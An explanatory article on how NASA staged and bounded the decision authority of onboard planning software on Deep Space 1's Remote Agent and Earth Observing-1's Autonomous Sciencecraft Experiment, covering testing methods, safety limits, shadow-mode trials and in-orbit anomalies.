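# How Earth Observing-1 and the Mars rovers were gradually allowed to decide for themselves

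## Why spacecraft decide for themselves, and how their software is approved

Between 2003 and 2026, NASA let software aboard five spacecraft make choices that people on the ground used to make. Earth Observing-1, a satellite in low orbit, began picking some of its own targets to photograph. Four Mars rovers (Spirit, Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance) began steering themselves around rocks, and three of them also began choosing which rocks to measure. Onboard software's decision authority is the set of choices it may carry out without a person approving each one. Engineers usually expanded that authority in steps, within fixed limits, and kept a way to take it back.

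### Short contacts and long delays

A satellite in low orbit can exchange signals with a ground station only while it passes overhead. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives a typical figure of eight ten-minute contacts a day. These add up to 80 minutes, so for about 94 per cent of the day nobody can watch the satellite or change its instructions. Operators also see little during a contact. Earth Observing-1's planning software could use at most 248 bytes per packet to report its own state, and data recorded between contacts took about a day to reach the team.

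Mars is also so far away that a signal takes between 8 and 42 minutes to get there and back, according to *Planetary Rover Systems* (Maimone, 2009), slides from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that runs the Mars rovers. Spirit and Opportunity covered about 120 metres an hour when they followed a path chosen on Earth. If someone on Earth had driven one by joystick, it would have travelled 16 to 84 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving the order to stop.

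The communication schedule limits a rover more than the speed of light does. Many missions share the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, and a rover nominally gets one set of commands a day. Spirit and Opportunity generally shut down from 17:00 to 09:00 local time, and people on Earth used those hours to plan the next sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours 40 minutes. If something unforeseen ended a drive early, the rest of the sol could easily be wasted.

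### Command sequences and fault protection

Spacecraft usually follow a command sequence, a list of timed instructions that people write on the ground and send up all at once. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, on the software that later ran Earth Observing-1, describes how this normally works. A team writes and transmits several days of activities, waits while the instruments collect data, brings all the data down, studies it, and only then decides what to put in the next sequence. A satellite run this way takes several days to respond to an eruption or a flood.

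Most of the work is checking. Operators compare each sequence with flight rules, which are standing restrictions on what the spacecraft may do. To keep an instrument from overheating, for example, they check that every command to turn it on is followed soon enough by a command to turn it off. Rover planners, the engineers who write and check a rover's driving and arm commands, also simulate a drive before sending the commands. Their sequences contain conditions as well as times, so the rover can do one thing if it reaches its goal and another if it does not.

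Even a spacecraft that only follows sequences has to make some decisions alone. Separate, simpler software called fault protection puts the spacecraft in a safe state when it crosses a limit. On Earth Observing-1, fault protection would shut down an instrument left on too long, whatever the sequence contained. Maimone distinguishes two kinds of driving fault on the rovers. A goal error means only that the rover did not reach its destination. A motion error means that a measurement such as tilt or motor current has gone out of range. After a fault that nobody planned for, the rover stops safely and waits for people to work out what happened. Because people could not stop the rover in time themselves, the programmed limits have to be conservative.

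Developers of more ambitious software have cited fault protection as a precedent. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) argue in *Remote Agent Experiment* that a program which plans its own activities does not differ in kind from fault protection, since both issue commands based on the spacecraft's current state and are predictable within bounds. The two are alike in those respects, but fault protection picks from a few responses that engineers prepared in advance, whereas a planner can produce a sequence that nobody has ever read.

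### Testbeds and readiness levels

Engineers try software first on a testbed, a ground copy or simulation of the spacecraft. Realistic testbeds are scarce and slow. Remote Agent, the program that Bernard and colleagues describe, ran NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of three days in May 1999. Its developers had cheap computers that could run a crude simulation of the mission at seven times real speed. On one of the two testbeds that included real flight hardware, they managed ten tests in four weeks. So they ran hundreds of varied cases on the crude simulations and reserved the best testbeds for the expected scenario and a few checks on the spacecraft's safety.

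NASA grades a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. Levels 4 to 9 run from the laboratory to routine use. The table below lists shortened definitions from NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* beside the evidence JPL requested for the Earth Observing-1 software.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence for Earth Observing-1's software |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Key parts work together in a laboratory | Runs on ordinary workstations with test data |
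| 5 | The whole chain works in a relevant environment | Runs on a laboratory testbed with a real-time processor |
| 6 | A prototype copes with realistic, full-scale problems | Runs on a testbed with the satellite's type of processor |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment | Meets each of four goals once in orbit |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests and demonstrations | Meets each of the four goals five times |
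| 9 | The system succeeds in actual missions | Runs the satellite full time |

The scale measures how much testing and use a system has had, and under what conditions, but not how much the system may decide. Software at level 9 might control one camera or a whole spacecraft, and people have to decide separately which it should be.

### Approving once, or approving in steps

Projects normally approve flight software through one-time certification, a single decision made before use and based on analysis and tests. Engineers write down what the software must do, testers check it against those requirements, review boards examine the results, and the project approves the software for launch. NASA requires the project manager to define and document the acceptance criteria. Its systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, include entrance and success criteria for the reviews along the way.

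This kind of approval makes later changes difficult, because every fix alters a program that has already passed its tests. In January 1999, the Remote Agent team set up a board to vote on each proposed change. It received 66 requests and turned down 18, including six of the last ten. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that the board often chose to keep a known bug and plan the mission to avoid triggering it, rather than fly modified code with little evidence that it worked.

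Testing works well for software that runs known sequences, because testers can run every sequence on the ground and see what happens. Software that chooses its own sequences has no finite list to test. JPL's engineers counted 38 quantities that could vary in a test of the Earth Observing-1 software. With only two values for each, there are 2^38 combinations, or about 270 billion.

Sampling helps, but its usefulness depends on how well the testers understand the mission. Remote Agent's testers assumed that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some real turns took over an hour. They also chose test cases so that every pair of values occurred together in at least one case. These tests could not reliably catch one of the planner's failures, which depended on three values at once: the time to start the engine, the time until the next photographs, and the length of a turn.

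The alternative is staged trust, in which the project grants authority in steps and each step depends on how the previous one went. Remote Agent's original schedule is an example. Its developers proposed starting with a 12-hour run in which the software would carry out a plan made on the ground, without using the engine. The next step, six days with onboard planning and the engine running, would follow only if the first run succeeded.

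A step toward autonomy is easier to grant when the software has an envelope, a set of fixed limits on place, time, power, tilt or commands within which it may choose. For example, a rover has an envelope if it may pick its own way around a boulder but must halt if it tilts past a set angle.

Another cautious step is shadow mode, in which the software makes and records a decision but the spacecraft doesn't act on it. Earth Observing-1 came close to this in March 2003, when it first ran cloud detection in orbit. The team tested the path for onboard software to issue commands two months later.

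Projects also justify relying on software or hardware by citing its flight heritage, its record of successful use in space. Deep Space 1, for example, based its flight software on that of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier NASA mission. But this record may not fully carry over to a new use. Under NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, a proven system's readiness drops from 9 to 5 when it goes into a different design and a different environment, at least until further analysis shows that the new use is close enough to the old one.

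### Remote Agent, May 1999

Remote Agent was the first artificial intelligence software to take primary command of a spacecraft, as JPL announced that day in *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. Deep Space 1 was then nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal took a little under seven minutes to reach it. Instead of a command sequence, operators gave the program two goals: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

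The software had three main parts. The first, a planner, turned the goals into a schedule. For example, determining the spacecraft's position required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, reserved time for the camera, and added a turn if the camera would be pointing the wrong way. Such a plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. The second part, an executive, broke each activity into individual commands and sent them. The third, called Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, worked out which component had probably failed, and proposed a repair.

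Remote Agent worked within tight limits. It could command the engine, the camera, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches. Every turn had to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. In March 1999 the project's managers forbade it to switch the camera off, because they worried about temperature changes, and cut the engine time from about four days to 12 hours so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid in July. A single command, from the ground or from fault protection, would disable the program. The developers set Remote Agent to react to a fault slightly earlier than fault protection would. If Remote Agent did not solve the problem fast enough, fault protection would shut it down and take over.

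The confidence-building first step never took place. On 6 May, before the experiment had started, Deep Space 1 had a fault and went into a safe state. Recovery took about a week, and the managers took back another week to prepare for the asteroid. With one week left, they went straight to a compressed two-day run that included onboard planning and the engine. Nayak and colleagues call this decision strong evidence of the project's confidence in the software, but the shortage of time explains it at least as well.

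Remote Agent's run began on the morning of 17 May. The planner handled a different list of asteroids from the one in the ground tests, as well as a simulated camera fault. At about seven the next morning, some 20 hours in, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger. The operators queried the program for a while and then stopped it, with about 70 per cent of the test objectives met.

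By late that afternoon they had found the cause. The executive ran as several threads, strands of a program that take turns on the processor, and two of them were stuck in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal from the other. On the ground, the same two threads had raced each other thousands of times without deadlocking. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that over 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed had not revealed the problem either.

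Havelund's group had already found the same type of error in another part of the executive two years before the flight. They had used a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which the threads of a simplified program can run. In this type of error, a thread checks whether anything new has happened, finds nothing, and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the signal arrives after the check but before the thread goes to sleep, the thread misses it. In 1997 the group suggested fixing the code they had examined by locking the two steps together so that nothing could come between them. The code that failed in flight lacked this protection.

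The deadlock is poor evidence against letting software plan, because it was an ordinary timing bug in the code that carried out the plan. It is much stronger evidence against relying on tests alone, although Remote Agent was an experiment and did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

The developers wrote a patch for the deadlock, and overnight they designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent therefore flew again on Friday 21 May with the deadlock still in place. A different fault occurred when a message about the engine's state never reached the program, but it did no harm, and the run met all the remaining objectives. The managers could risk flying with the bug because the run was short, the bug was rare, and they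 could switch the program off.

The people who built Remote Agent disagree about whether it made NASA more willing to fly highly autonomous spacecraft. Nayak and colleagues wrote within weeks of the experiment that it probably had. Ron Garret, who led the development of one of Remote Agent's components, disagreed in the abstract of a talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012). He called it a resounding technological success and a political disaster, and blamed it for the absence of any fully autonomous interplanetary mission since. That is a lot to blame on one week in May. In March 1997, long before anything went wrong in space, the project had already reduced Remote Agent from a part of the main flight software to a six-day experiment.

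In 1997 Deep Space 1's project manager, David Lehman, asked how anyone would test a program like Remote Agent when ordinary flight software was already hard enough to test. Three years later, in the team's own account, Bernard and colleagues conceded that the more ways the parts of a system can interact, the harder it is to guarantee that the system will always work. They had no method for predicting how Remote Agent would behave in new situations, so they found it difficult to state the exact limits within which it was sure to act correctly.

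## Earth Observing-1: from detecting clouds to planning its own observations

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for photographing land. The satellite had met all its goals by January 2002, when its extended mission began, so NASA could risk testing unproven software on it. But the mission had cost more than $100 million, and JPL expected that losing the satellite would badly set back autonomy on other spacecraft.

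JPL had designed the software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), for an Air Force mission called Techsat-21. After that mission was cancelled, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues adapted ASE for Earth Observing-1, as they explain in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent*. From autumn 2002 they worked with the satellite's operators at Goddard Space Flight Center, a NASA centre in Maryland.

The operators' existing routine made it hard to react to events. *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, describes a weekly meeting at which scientists and engineers agreed on the next week's pictures. A mission planner then scheduled the satellite's turns and its downlinks (transmissions of data to the ground), sorted out clashes by hand, and sent up one day's commands at a time. Pictures often took days to reach the scientists, because the ground stations stored them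 on tapes that somebody had to deliver. If a picture showed a forest fire, the request for another picture usually waited for the next meeting. ASE was meant to examine a picture, decide whether it deserved a follow-up, and change the plan on the satellite within hours.

### How the software read a picture

ASE worked with Hyperion, an instrument that measures the light from each 30-metre square of ground in 220 narrow wavelength bands. The satellite's processor was far too slow to examine them all. ASE's share of it was about 4 million instructions per second, while a desktop computer of the time could run 2,000 to 3,000 million. So after each picture, the software copied just 12 bands from the data recorder into memory. Six were always for detecting clouds, and the other six depended on what the scientists wanted to find.

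Small programs called classifiers then sorted the pixels, mostly by checking whether the brightness in certain bands, or the ratio between two bands, passed a threshold. The thermal classifier, which Davies, Chien and colleagues describe in *Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy*, compared four infrared wavelengths between 1.25 and 2.28 micrometres, because hot lava usually gives off more light at the longer ones. Another classifier labelled each pixel as snow, water, ice or land. Dividing the number of ice pixels on a lake by the total number of ice and water pixels showed how much of the surface had frozen. The flood classifier compared the area of water with that in an earlier picture, although clouds or heavy smoke could make it fail.

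Each classifier reduced the picture to a score, such as the number of hot pixels. Scientists had decided beforehand what score would justify another picture, so the software was still applying their definition of what was interesting to pictures that nobody had seen.

### How the planner repaired a plan

If the score was high enough, ASE passed a request to its planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). CASPER contained a model of the satellite, which listed the activities it could perform, the power and memory each one used, and the rules a valid plan had to satisfy. CASPER added the new request to the existing plan and then fixed any conflicts this caused, a method its developers call iterative repair.

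Chien and colleagues illustrate it with two observations that together use too much power. Suppose, to put numbers on their example, that the satellite can spare 100 watts and each observation needs 60. One observation lasts from 10:00 to 10:10 and the other from 10:06 to 10:16, so the plan requires 120 watts between 10:06 and 10:10. CASPER would deal with this as follows:

1. It compares the planned use of power with the supply and records a conflict from 10:06 to 10:10.
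2. It looks up the kinds of change that can resolve a power conflict, such as deleting an observation or moving one.
3. It selects one of them by rules of thumb. Say it selects moving.
4. It selects the observation to move, say the later one.
5. It finds another time when the satellite will pass over that target, and moves the observation there.
6. It checks the plan again. If the observation now clashes with a downlink, CASPER repairs that conflict in the same way.

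The process stops as soon as no conflicts remain, even if a better plan exists. The ground version of the planner could also undo earlier choices and improve a valid plan to better match people's preferences. Tran, Chien and colleagues report in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that they removed these and other features from CASPER to make it smaller. Even then, uploading all of ASE to the satellite would have taken an estimated 30 days. Compressing the code cut this to about five days.

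Memory also limited how far ahead CASPER could plan in detail. Each observation consisted of about 78 smaller activities, and the satellite made around 100 observations a week. A detailed plan for the week would have needed 224 megabytes, but CASPER had only 32. It therefore kept a rough plan for the week and worked out the details about six hours in advance.

### From the plan to the satellite

Like Remote Agent, ASE had an executive to carry out its plans, the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL). SCL turned each of CASPER's activities into individual commands, sometimes hundreds of them. CASPER took tens of minutes to revise a plan, whereas SCL could react within seconds. Before sending a command, SCL checked that the satellite was ready for it. If it wasn't, SCL could usually delay the command, as Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Safe Agents in Space* (2005). After sending a command,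 SCL checked that it had arrived and, a little later, that it had had the expected effect.

The satellite's original flight software remained in place beneath ASE. It received ASE's commands in the same form as commands from the ground, so ASE could not make the satellite do anything that operators could not have ordered. The flight software also kept its fault protection, which could reject a dangerous command from any source. All of ASE's commands passed through one small program, the bridge. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, point out that this gave the operators a single place to switch ASE's control of the satellite on or off.

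### Mount Erebus, 7 May 2004

Mount Erebus in Antarctica was the first volcano on which ASE was shown to work. The team chose it because its lava lake is reliably present, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

Hyperion took a picture of Erebus at night. ASE copied the bands it needed, ran the thermal classifier, and detected heat from the lava. CASPER then scheduled another observation of Erebus at the next opportunity, which meant dropping a routine observation of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy. ASE also made a thumbnail of the classifier's result, counted the hot pixels, and sent both to the ground with the satellite's ordinary status data. Davies and colleagues had this information two hours after the picture was taken. Five hours after that, the satellite took the second picture, which also showed heat.

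JPL's press release, *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano*, compares this with the months it could take to learn that a remote volcano was active. But Erebus was already known to be active, so the test showed that every step worked, from the camera to the new plan, but not how well ASE would find an unexpected eruption. Better evidence came later in 2004, when Mount St Helens in the United States erupted and ASE obtained a series of pictures, with one detection triggering the next observation.

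ASE also had fewer options than the Erebus story suggests. JPL's flight log lists just two possible follow-up targets for that day, Erebus and Stromboli, and people had to send up the details of any follow-up picture before ASE analysed the first one. The scientists wanted to give broader instructions, such as photographing a target on every pass until the event was over, but couldn't, partly because nobody could predict the satellite's position precisely enough. The time of a pass predicted two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, and a picture took only about eight seconds.

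### The limits on ASE

The satellite had two processors of the same type, a main one that controlled the satellite and another that ran the data recorder. The team put ASE on the recorder's processor so that the main processor would keep working if ASE crashed or used too much computing time. ASE could still send harmful commands to the main processor, so the team needed other safeguards against those.

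Specialists in each part of the satellite, such as its power supply or steering, went through the commands that ASE could send and listed how each might cause damage. For each danger, the team added safeguards at as many levels as it reasonably could. One danger was overheating, so Hyperion could not stay on for more than 19 minutes, or the satellite's other main camera for more than 60. The operators' checks and fault protection already guarded against this, and CASPER and SCL each added another level of protection.

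In CASPER's model, every observation included commands to switch the instrument on and to switch it off within the permitted time. If the second command did not take effect, an SCL rule that timed the instrument would send another. If SCL had also stopped working, the original flight software would shut the instrument down. The team protected the instruments from direct sunlight in a similar way. CASPER planned spacecraft turns only for times when the instrument covers would be closed, SCL would not start a turn while they were open, and fault protection would respond if an open instrument pointed near the Sun.

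These checks, which JPL describes as triply redundant, were not fully independent, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. For example, CASPER's rule that the recorder could hold at most 63 files became a matching check in SCL. Generating the checks prevented copying mistakes, but a wrong number in CASPER's model would also be wrong in SCL. Only the operators' checks and the flight software's fault protection came from outside ASE. Cichy and colleagues acknowledge that fault protection was not foolproof, and they did not want ASE to rely on it.

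SCL also did not make all of its checks. Readings from the satellite sometimes arrived too slowly for SCL to check the satellite's condition before and after every command. The team also left out several checks for commands that had to go out at an exact moment. JPL admits that without these checks SCL could not ensure that a command was safe, and sent it much as the old timed sequences would have done. CASPER's planning rules and fault protection, the levels on either side of SCL, still applied to these commands.

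People on the ground still predicted the satellite's orbit and sent up a table of when it would pass over each target and where it would have to point. CASPER could choose only from this table. ASE's test plans never involved the thrusters that maintained the orbit, and ASE could send commands only during periods that the operators had set aside for it.

The ground team also managed the satellite's momentum. The satellite turned by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, which are heavy spinning discs. It had three wheels instead of the usual four, which complicated the calculations. The right settings for each turn depended on where the satellite had been pointing before and how fast its wheels were already spinning, so the ground team's numbers could have become wrong if CASPER changed the order of the pictures.

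Rabideau and colleagues solved this simply by having the satellite turn to face straight down and bring its wheels back to a standard speed after every picture. Every turn toward a target then began from the same state, so the settings stayed correct whatever order the pictures were taken in. This sometimes added unnecessary turns, but it let CASPER rearrange pictures without taking over the calculations.

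### Testing on the ground

The team could check CASPER against three years of sequences that people had written and the satellite had carried out. Cichy and colleagues gave CASPER old requests and compared its commands with the ones the operators had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, CASPER's model might be missing a rule. The team also fed recordings of the satellite's responses into ASE and compared them with the model's predictions. They repeated this until the model agreed with the records.

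JPL could not use old sequences to test how CASPER would handle new situations, so it also designed artificial tests. Each simulated seven days of operation. Testers could vary 22 quantities that described the satellite's condition, such as whether a cover was open, and 16 that described the task, such as how long a picture should take. Even with only two values for each of these 38 quantities, there were too many combinations for JPL to test them all.

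JPL instead picked five values for each quantity: the normal one, two at the edges of the acceptable range, and two extremes. The normal length of a picture, for instance, was eight seconds, and anything from four to twelve was acceptable. The simplest tests changed one quantity at a time and kept the rest normal, so when one failed, it was easy to see which quantity was responsible. With four other values for each of 38 quantities, plus one test with everything normal, there were 153 of these tests, which JPL rounds to 150.

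Some failures occur only when two quantities have unusual values at once. There are 703 ways to choose two of the 38 quantities, and each pair can take 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 17,575 cases. JPL could not run that many tests, but each test sets all 38 quantities and so covers one combination for every pair. At least 25 tests are necessary, because a test can cover only one of a pair's 25 combinations. JPL planned to cover all 17,575 cases with fewer than 100 tests. The method came from Remote Agent, whose testers had used it and still missed a failure that depended on three values.

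Nearly all of these tests included something unusual, so they were weak evidence of how the software would perform on ordinary days. JPL therefore added tests with random values, most of them close to normal. In other tests, the simulated satellite behaved differently from what CASPER had predicted, or its condition suddenly changed partway through.

The team had two months for testing and spent two-thirds of that time examining results and repeating earlier tests after changes to the software. The remaining time allowed about 2,400 runs of new tests, at two hours per run. A program checked each run for crashes, broken safety rules and missed goals. Cichy and colleagues concentrated on safety, since they could tolerate a missed picture but not damage to the satellite.

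Most runs used ordinary workstations, which could test CASPER's model but could not reproduce the satellite's timing. Three testbeds had the same type of processor as the satellite, but they were slow and had no real instruments. Several of ASE's later problems came from differences between these testbeds and the satellite.

### One step at a time in orbit

Tran and colleagues planned the flights in phases of increasing autonomy, partly to build confidence in the software. On 22 March 2003, ASE's cloud detection ran on the satellite for the first time. It labelled pixels but did not control anything. In May, the team started the bridge and SCL during contacts with the ground and had them send a few simple commands. The software could now command the satellite, but people chose the commands and watched the results as they arrived.

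Next, in July, the team tested CASPER's plans without running CASPER on the satellite. They ran ASE on a workstation with a simulation of an upcoming orbit and recorded the commands it produced. They then added these commands to the normal sequence for that day, and the satellite carried them out with its old software. Unlike in shadow mode, the satellite acted on CASPER's decisions, but people could read them first. The first plan, on 21 July, was for a picture of the Yukon River. Three more followed by mid-August, and all of them worked.

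CASPER planned an activity on board for the first time on 29 October 2003. It opened and closed Hyperion's cover, took a calibration measurement in the dark, and sent the data to the ground. The task was modest because it did not involve photographing a target. The first attempt to do that, in November, ended when the recorder's processor restarted.

On 8 January 2004, CASPER planned and carried out a complete observation. Under ASE's control, the satellite set its wheel speeds, turned toward the target, took the picture, turned back, and sent the data down. The process took several hours, far longer than a ground contact. At first the team arranged to be in contact while the satellite was taking the picture, but later they let the entire sequence run out of contact. By the end of January, ASE had completed five observations.

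In these tests, CASPER decided when and how to carry out an observation, but people still chose the target. In February, a planning program on the ground twice chose between lakes using cloud forecasts. On 17 March, ASE chose a target on board the satellite. It photographed the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, checked the picture for clouds, and used the result to choose its next target, Port-au-Prince in Haiti. This was the first time the software's own analysis of a picture had changed what the satellite did.

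The team carried out each of the early tests in much the same way. About a week beforehand, they agreed on a scenario and ran it several times on a testbed. They uploaded ASE's code several days early. On the day of the test, the satellite usually took some pictures with its ordinary timed commands while CASPER and SCL ran idle in the background. The team uploaded the goals a few hours before the test. Afterward, they reset the recorder's processor, which restarted with the original software.

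Because of this reset, ASE automatically lost its authority at the end of every test. It stayed off unless the team restarted it, so they did not need to act if they doubted a result.

After each flight, engineers compared the satellite's records with those from the testbed. CASPER's status reports showed which conflict it had worked on, what change it had made, and how many conflicts remained, so engineers could replay its decisions on the ground. The reports had no room for the options CASPER had rejected, which made it harder to tell why it had chosen a particular repair.

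These comparisons uncovered an error that ground tests could not have found, because the testbeds only simulated the instruments. In orbit, the instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after ASE had sent it, a long delay for an eight-second picture. The team measured the delay over several flights and then had SCL send the command earlier.

### Pretending to delete a picture

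ASE was supposed to delete pictures that were too cloudy, which would free space on the recorder and save time on downlinks. This required more caution than its other abilities, because if it deleted a good picture by mistake, nobody would be able to look at the picture and discover the error.

To test this ability, the team put a dummy activity in the plan in place of the deletion. ASE took a picture, measured the cloud cover, and recorded whether it would have deleted the file. The satellite then sent the picture to the ground either way, so people could check whether ASE had been right.

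ASE actually turned the satellite, took the picture and sent the data, but it ran in shadow mode for deletion, which was only simulated. The team could therefore gather evidence about the riskiest decision without holding back the rest of the test. This used only some space on the recorder and part of a downlink.

### Four abilities, five successes each

JPL's ASE team and the programme that funded the experiment had signed an agreement on what would count as success. It required five successes for each of four abilities, or 20 in total. The table gives the conditions and the dates on which JPL counts them as met.

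| Ability | What had to happen | Successes in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data down | ASE plans and carries out a downlink within a week of the request | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
| Taking a picture | ASE plans and takes a picture of a given place within two weeks of the request | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
| Selecting data | ASE keeps or discards data depending on what a classifier finds | 25 March, 29 April, 7, 12 and 14 May |
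| Choosing a new target | ASE picks the next picture depending on what a classifier finds, at least once within 48 hours | 17 and 25 March, 29 April, 7 and 12 May |

Under the agreement, the original picture and a record of ASE's decision together served as evidence of data selection, so a dummy deletion could count.

The 20 successes came from only 11 runs, because most runs counted toward two abilities. Every January run, for example, involved both taking a picture and sending it to Earth. The agreement set no limit on failures. Of the eight runs between 17 March and 14 May, two failed completely, on 1 and 7 April, and the team tried again. Five successes at each task showed that ASE could do it repeatedly, but not how often it would fail.

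JPL's records also differ on one of the successes. The table lists 25 March as a success for choosing a new target, but the flight log lists that attempt as unsuccessful because clouds covered the whole picture, and lists 14 May as a success instead. Both versions give a total of five successes. JPL declared the software fully validated in May 2004.

None of the four criteria measured safety directly, so an unsafe run could in principle have met them as long as the right data reached the ground. The team had handled safety separately, through the hazard review, the ground tests and the limits on what ASE could command.

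After ASE met the criteria, the satellite still returned to its old software at the end of each run. ASE's longest planned test came in September 2004, when it operated the satellite for 100 hours. JPL then adopted ASE as the satellite's main planning and control system, and the returns to the old software ended. The summary of JPL's report dates the adoption to November 2004, but the rest of the report describes ASE as running around the clock from January 2005.

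JPL acknowledges that nobody had intended the experiment to take this last step and run the satellite full time, so the software had not gone through all the tests that operational software must normally pass. JPL relied on further testing and the software's record in orbit to make up for this.

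## Earth Observing-1: faults, updates and routine operation

By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies in ASE's operation in orbit. The term covers any departure from expected behaviour, harmful or not. Two of the most serious had no obvious cause, so the team had to decide how long to keep looking for one before flying ASE again.

### The recorder switches off, November 2003

On 19 November 2003, CASPER controlled the photographing of a target for the first time. Near the end of the recording, while the satellite was out of contact, the data recorder switched off. ASE's code and logs, the best evidence of what had happened, disappeared from its memory.

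According to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, the JPL and Goddard teams then agreed to study the data the satellite had sent down, repeat the test on a testbed under different conditions, and check some of the satellite's automatic responses to faults. If three weeks passed without an explanation, they would fly ASE again anyway. On that flight the satellite would photograph a ground station, so that engineers would be in contact with it while it took the picture and could watch if the fault recurred.

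They found the cause after two and a half weeks. At the end of a recording, the recorder's processor had been 80 per cent busy on the testbed but was 100 per cent busy in orbit. One of ASE's tasks also had a higher priority than memory scrubbing, a background job that finds and corrects errors in memory, so scrubbing got no processor time. The satellite's original software treated scrubbing as critical and, according to JPL, restarted the processor after eight seconds without it. Fault protection on the main processor then cut the recorder's power because the restart came during a recording.

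The testbed never reproduced the fault, and the available documentation did not mention the eight-second rule, which engineers found by reading the code. The rule was unnecessary because scrubbing only has to cover the memory a certain number of times a day, so a short delay does no harm. The engineers changed the original software so that a delay would produce an error message instead of a shutdown.

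ASE had used processor time that the older software needed. The resulting delay was harmless, but it triggered a safeguard that caused a shutdown. The team's hazard review had concentrated on the commands ASE could send, so it was poorly suited to finding a problem that didn't involve a dangerous command.

### The planner crashes, early 2005

The second fault occurred in January 2005 according to Chien and colleagues, or on 7 February according to JPL's log. The team had recently installed a new version of ASE. CASPER crashed while the satellite was out of contact and had nothing scheduled. The recorder's processor restarted, and the satellite went back to its original software.

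By this time ASE had been working successfully for about a year and had taken some 800 pictures. The operators were comfortable with it, and the team set a shorter limit of two weeks, after which ASE would start again even if nobody had found the cause.

Engineers could not explain the crash from the satellite's data, and again could not reproduce it on the testbed. They then went through everything that was new in the release and found that a routine for summarising heat measurements was writing its results to the wrong place in memory, over data that CASPER needed. CASPER crashed only later, when it tried to use that data, which is why the satellite had seemed to be doing nothing at the time. The team had tested the routine on the ground, but the testbed had no data recorder to supply valid pictures, so the error had not shown up.

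### Flying again without an explanation

The three-week rule makes more sense as a decision to tolerate a risk than as reliance on ASE's record, because ASE hardly had one in 2003. CASPER had planned an activity on board only once before. ASE ran on the recorder's processor, so if the fault had recurred, the team would probably have lost a picture and some time but not the satellite. Photographing a ground station would also have given the engineers much better evidence.

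The two-week rule was based more on the trust ASE had earned, but ASE had earned it mostly with earlier versions, and the crash came after an update. Its record therefore supported going back to the old version more than restarting the new one. Going back might not have been practical, though, because a major release took about three weeks to upload.

The time limit kept the search for the fault's cause from continuing indefinitely, and because the team had agreed on it in advance, nobody could cut the search short out of impatience. It did not make an unexplained fault any less likely to recur, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of a repeat was very real.

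The team never had to use the three-week rule. JPL's dates put the next fault on 21 February, so ASE was running again within two weeks of the second fault. On 26 February, after the spacecraft took a picture of Peru, SCL commanded a camera cover to close, did not detect that it had closed, and sent the command again. The cover had closed the first time, but the processor was too busy for SCL to register it. The team kept flying, though Tran and colleagues were still looking for the reason when they described the case later that year. The extra command did no harm, but an overloaded processor had also caused the shutdown in 2003.

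### What went wrong, and how often

The mission lost pictures in only four of the roughly 25 anomalies, although it lost 11 in one of them. JPL points out that the anomalies occurred over more than 22 months and that many were minor. ASE took over 3,000 pictures in the same period. Anomalies were generally more frequent after the team installed a new release.

JPL says the most common type of anomaly was an error in CASPER's or SCL's model of the satellite. But of the 14 anomalies it describes in detail, six were programming errors, five were modelling errors and three were operator mistakes.

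One modelling error prevented a downlink in July 2004. SCL would not turn on the transmitter until its voltage and current were at the right level, but those readings were valid only when the transmitter was already on. The testbed had no transmitter, and its simulation always supplied the "on" values, so the mistake had gone unnoticed. SCL correctly did not clear the recorder, because the pictures had not reached the ground. Operators sent them down manually, and the team removed the faulty check.

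Other faults arose because people and ASE were controlling the satellite at the same time. On 31 January 2005, operators held an unscheduled contact and turned the transmitter on themselves. CASPER's model allowed the transmitter to be turned on only when it was off, but the plan now seemed to require turning it on when it was already on. CASPER resolved this conflict by deleting the next scheduled contact. When the operators turned the transmitter off again, CASPER did not restore the contact, because adding one so close to its start time was too risky. The team solved the problem by removing the switching rule from the model.

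The fault that caused the loss of 11 pictures began on 21 February 2005 with two overlapping observations. While trying to separate them, CASPER left the satellite in an abnormal state that it could not correct. This state conflicted with every later observation, so CASPER deleted them. The team patched the scheduling method, but a similar fault occurred on 19 June, when CASPER scheduled a command to open the instrument covers without the matching command to close them. It again began deleting observations, but a command to turn the satellite back toward Earth remained in the plan. SCL turned the satellite only with the covers closed, so it closed them first, and this returned the satellite to a normal state.

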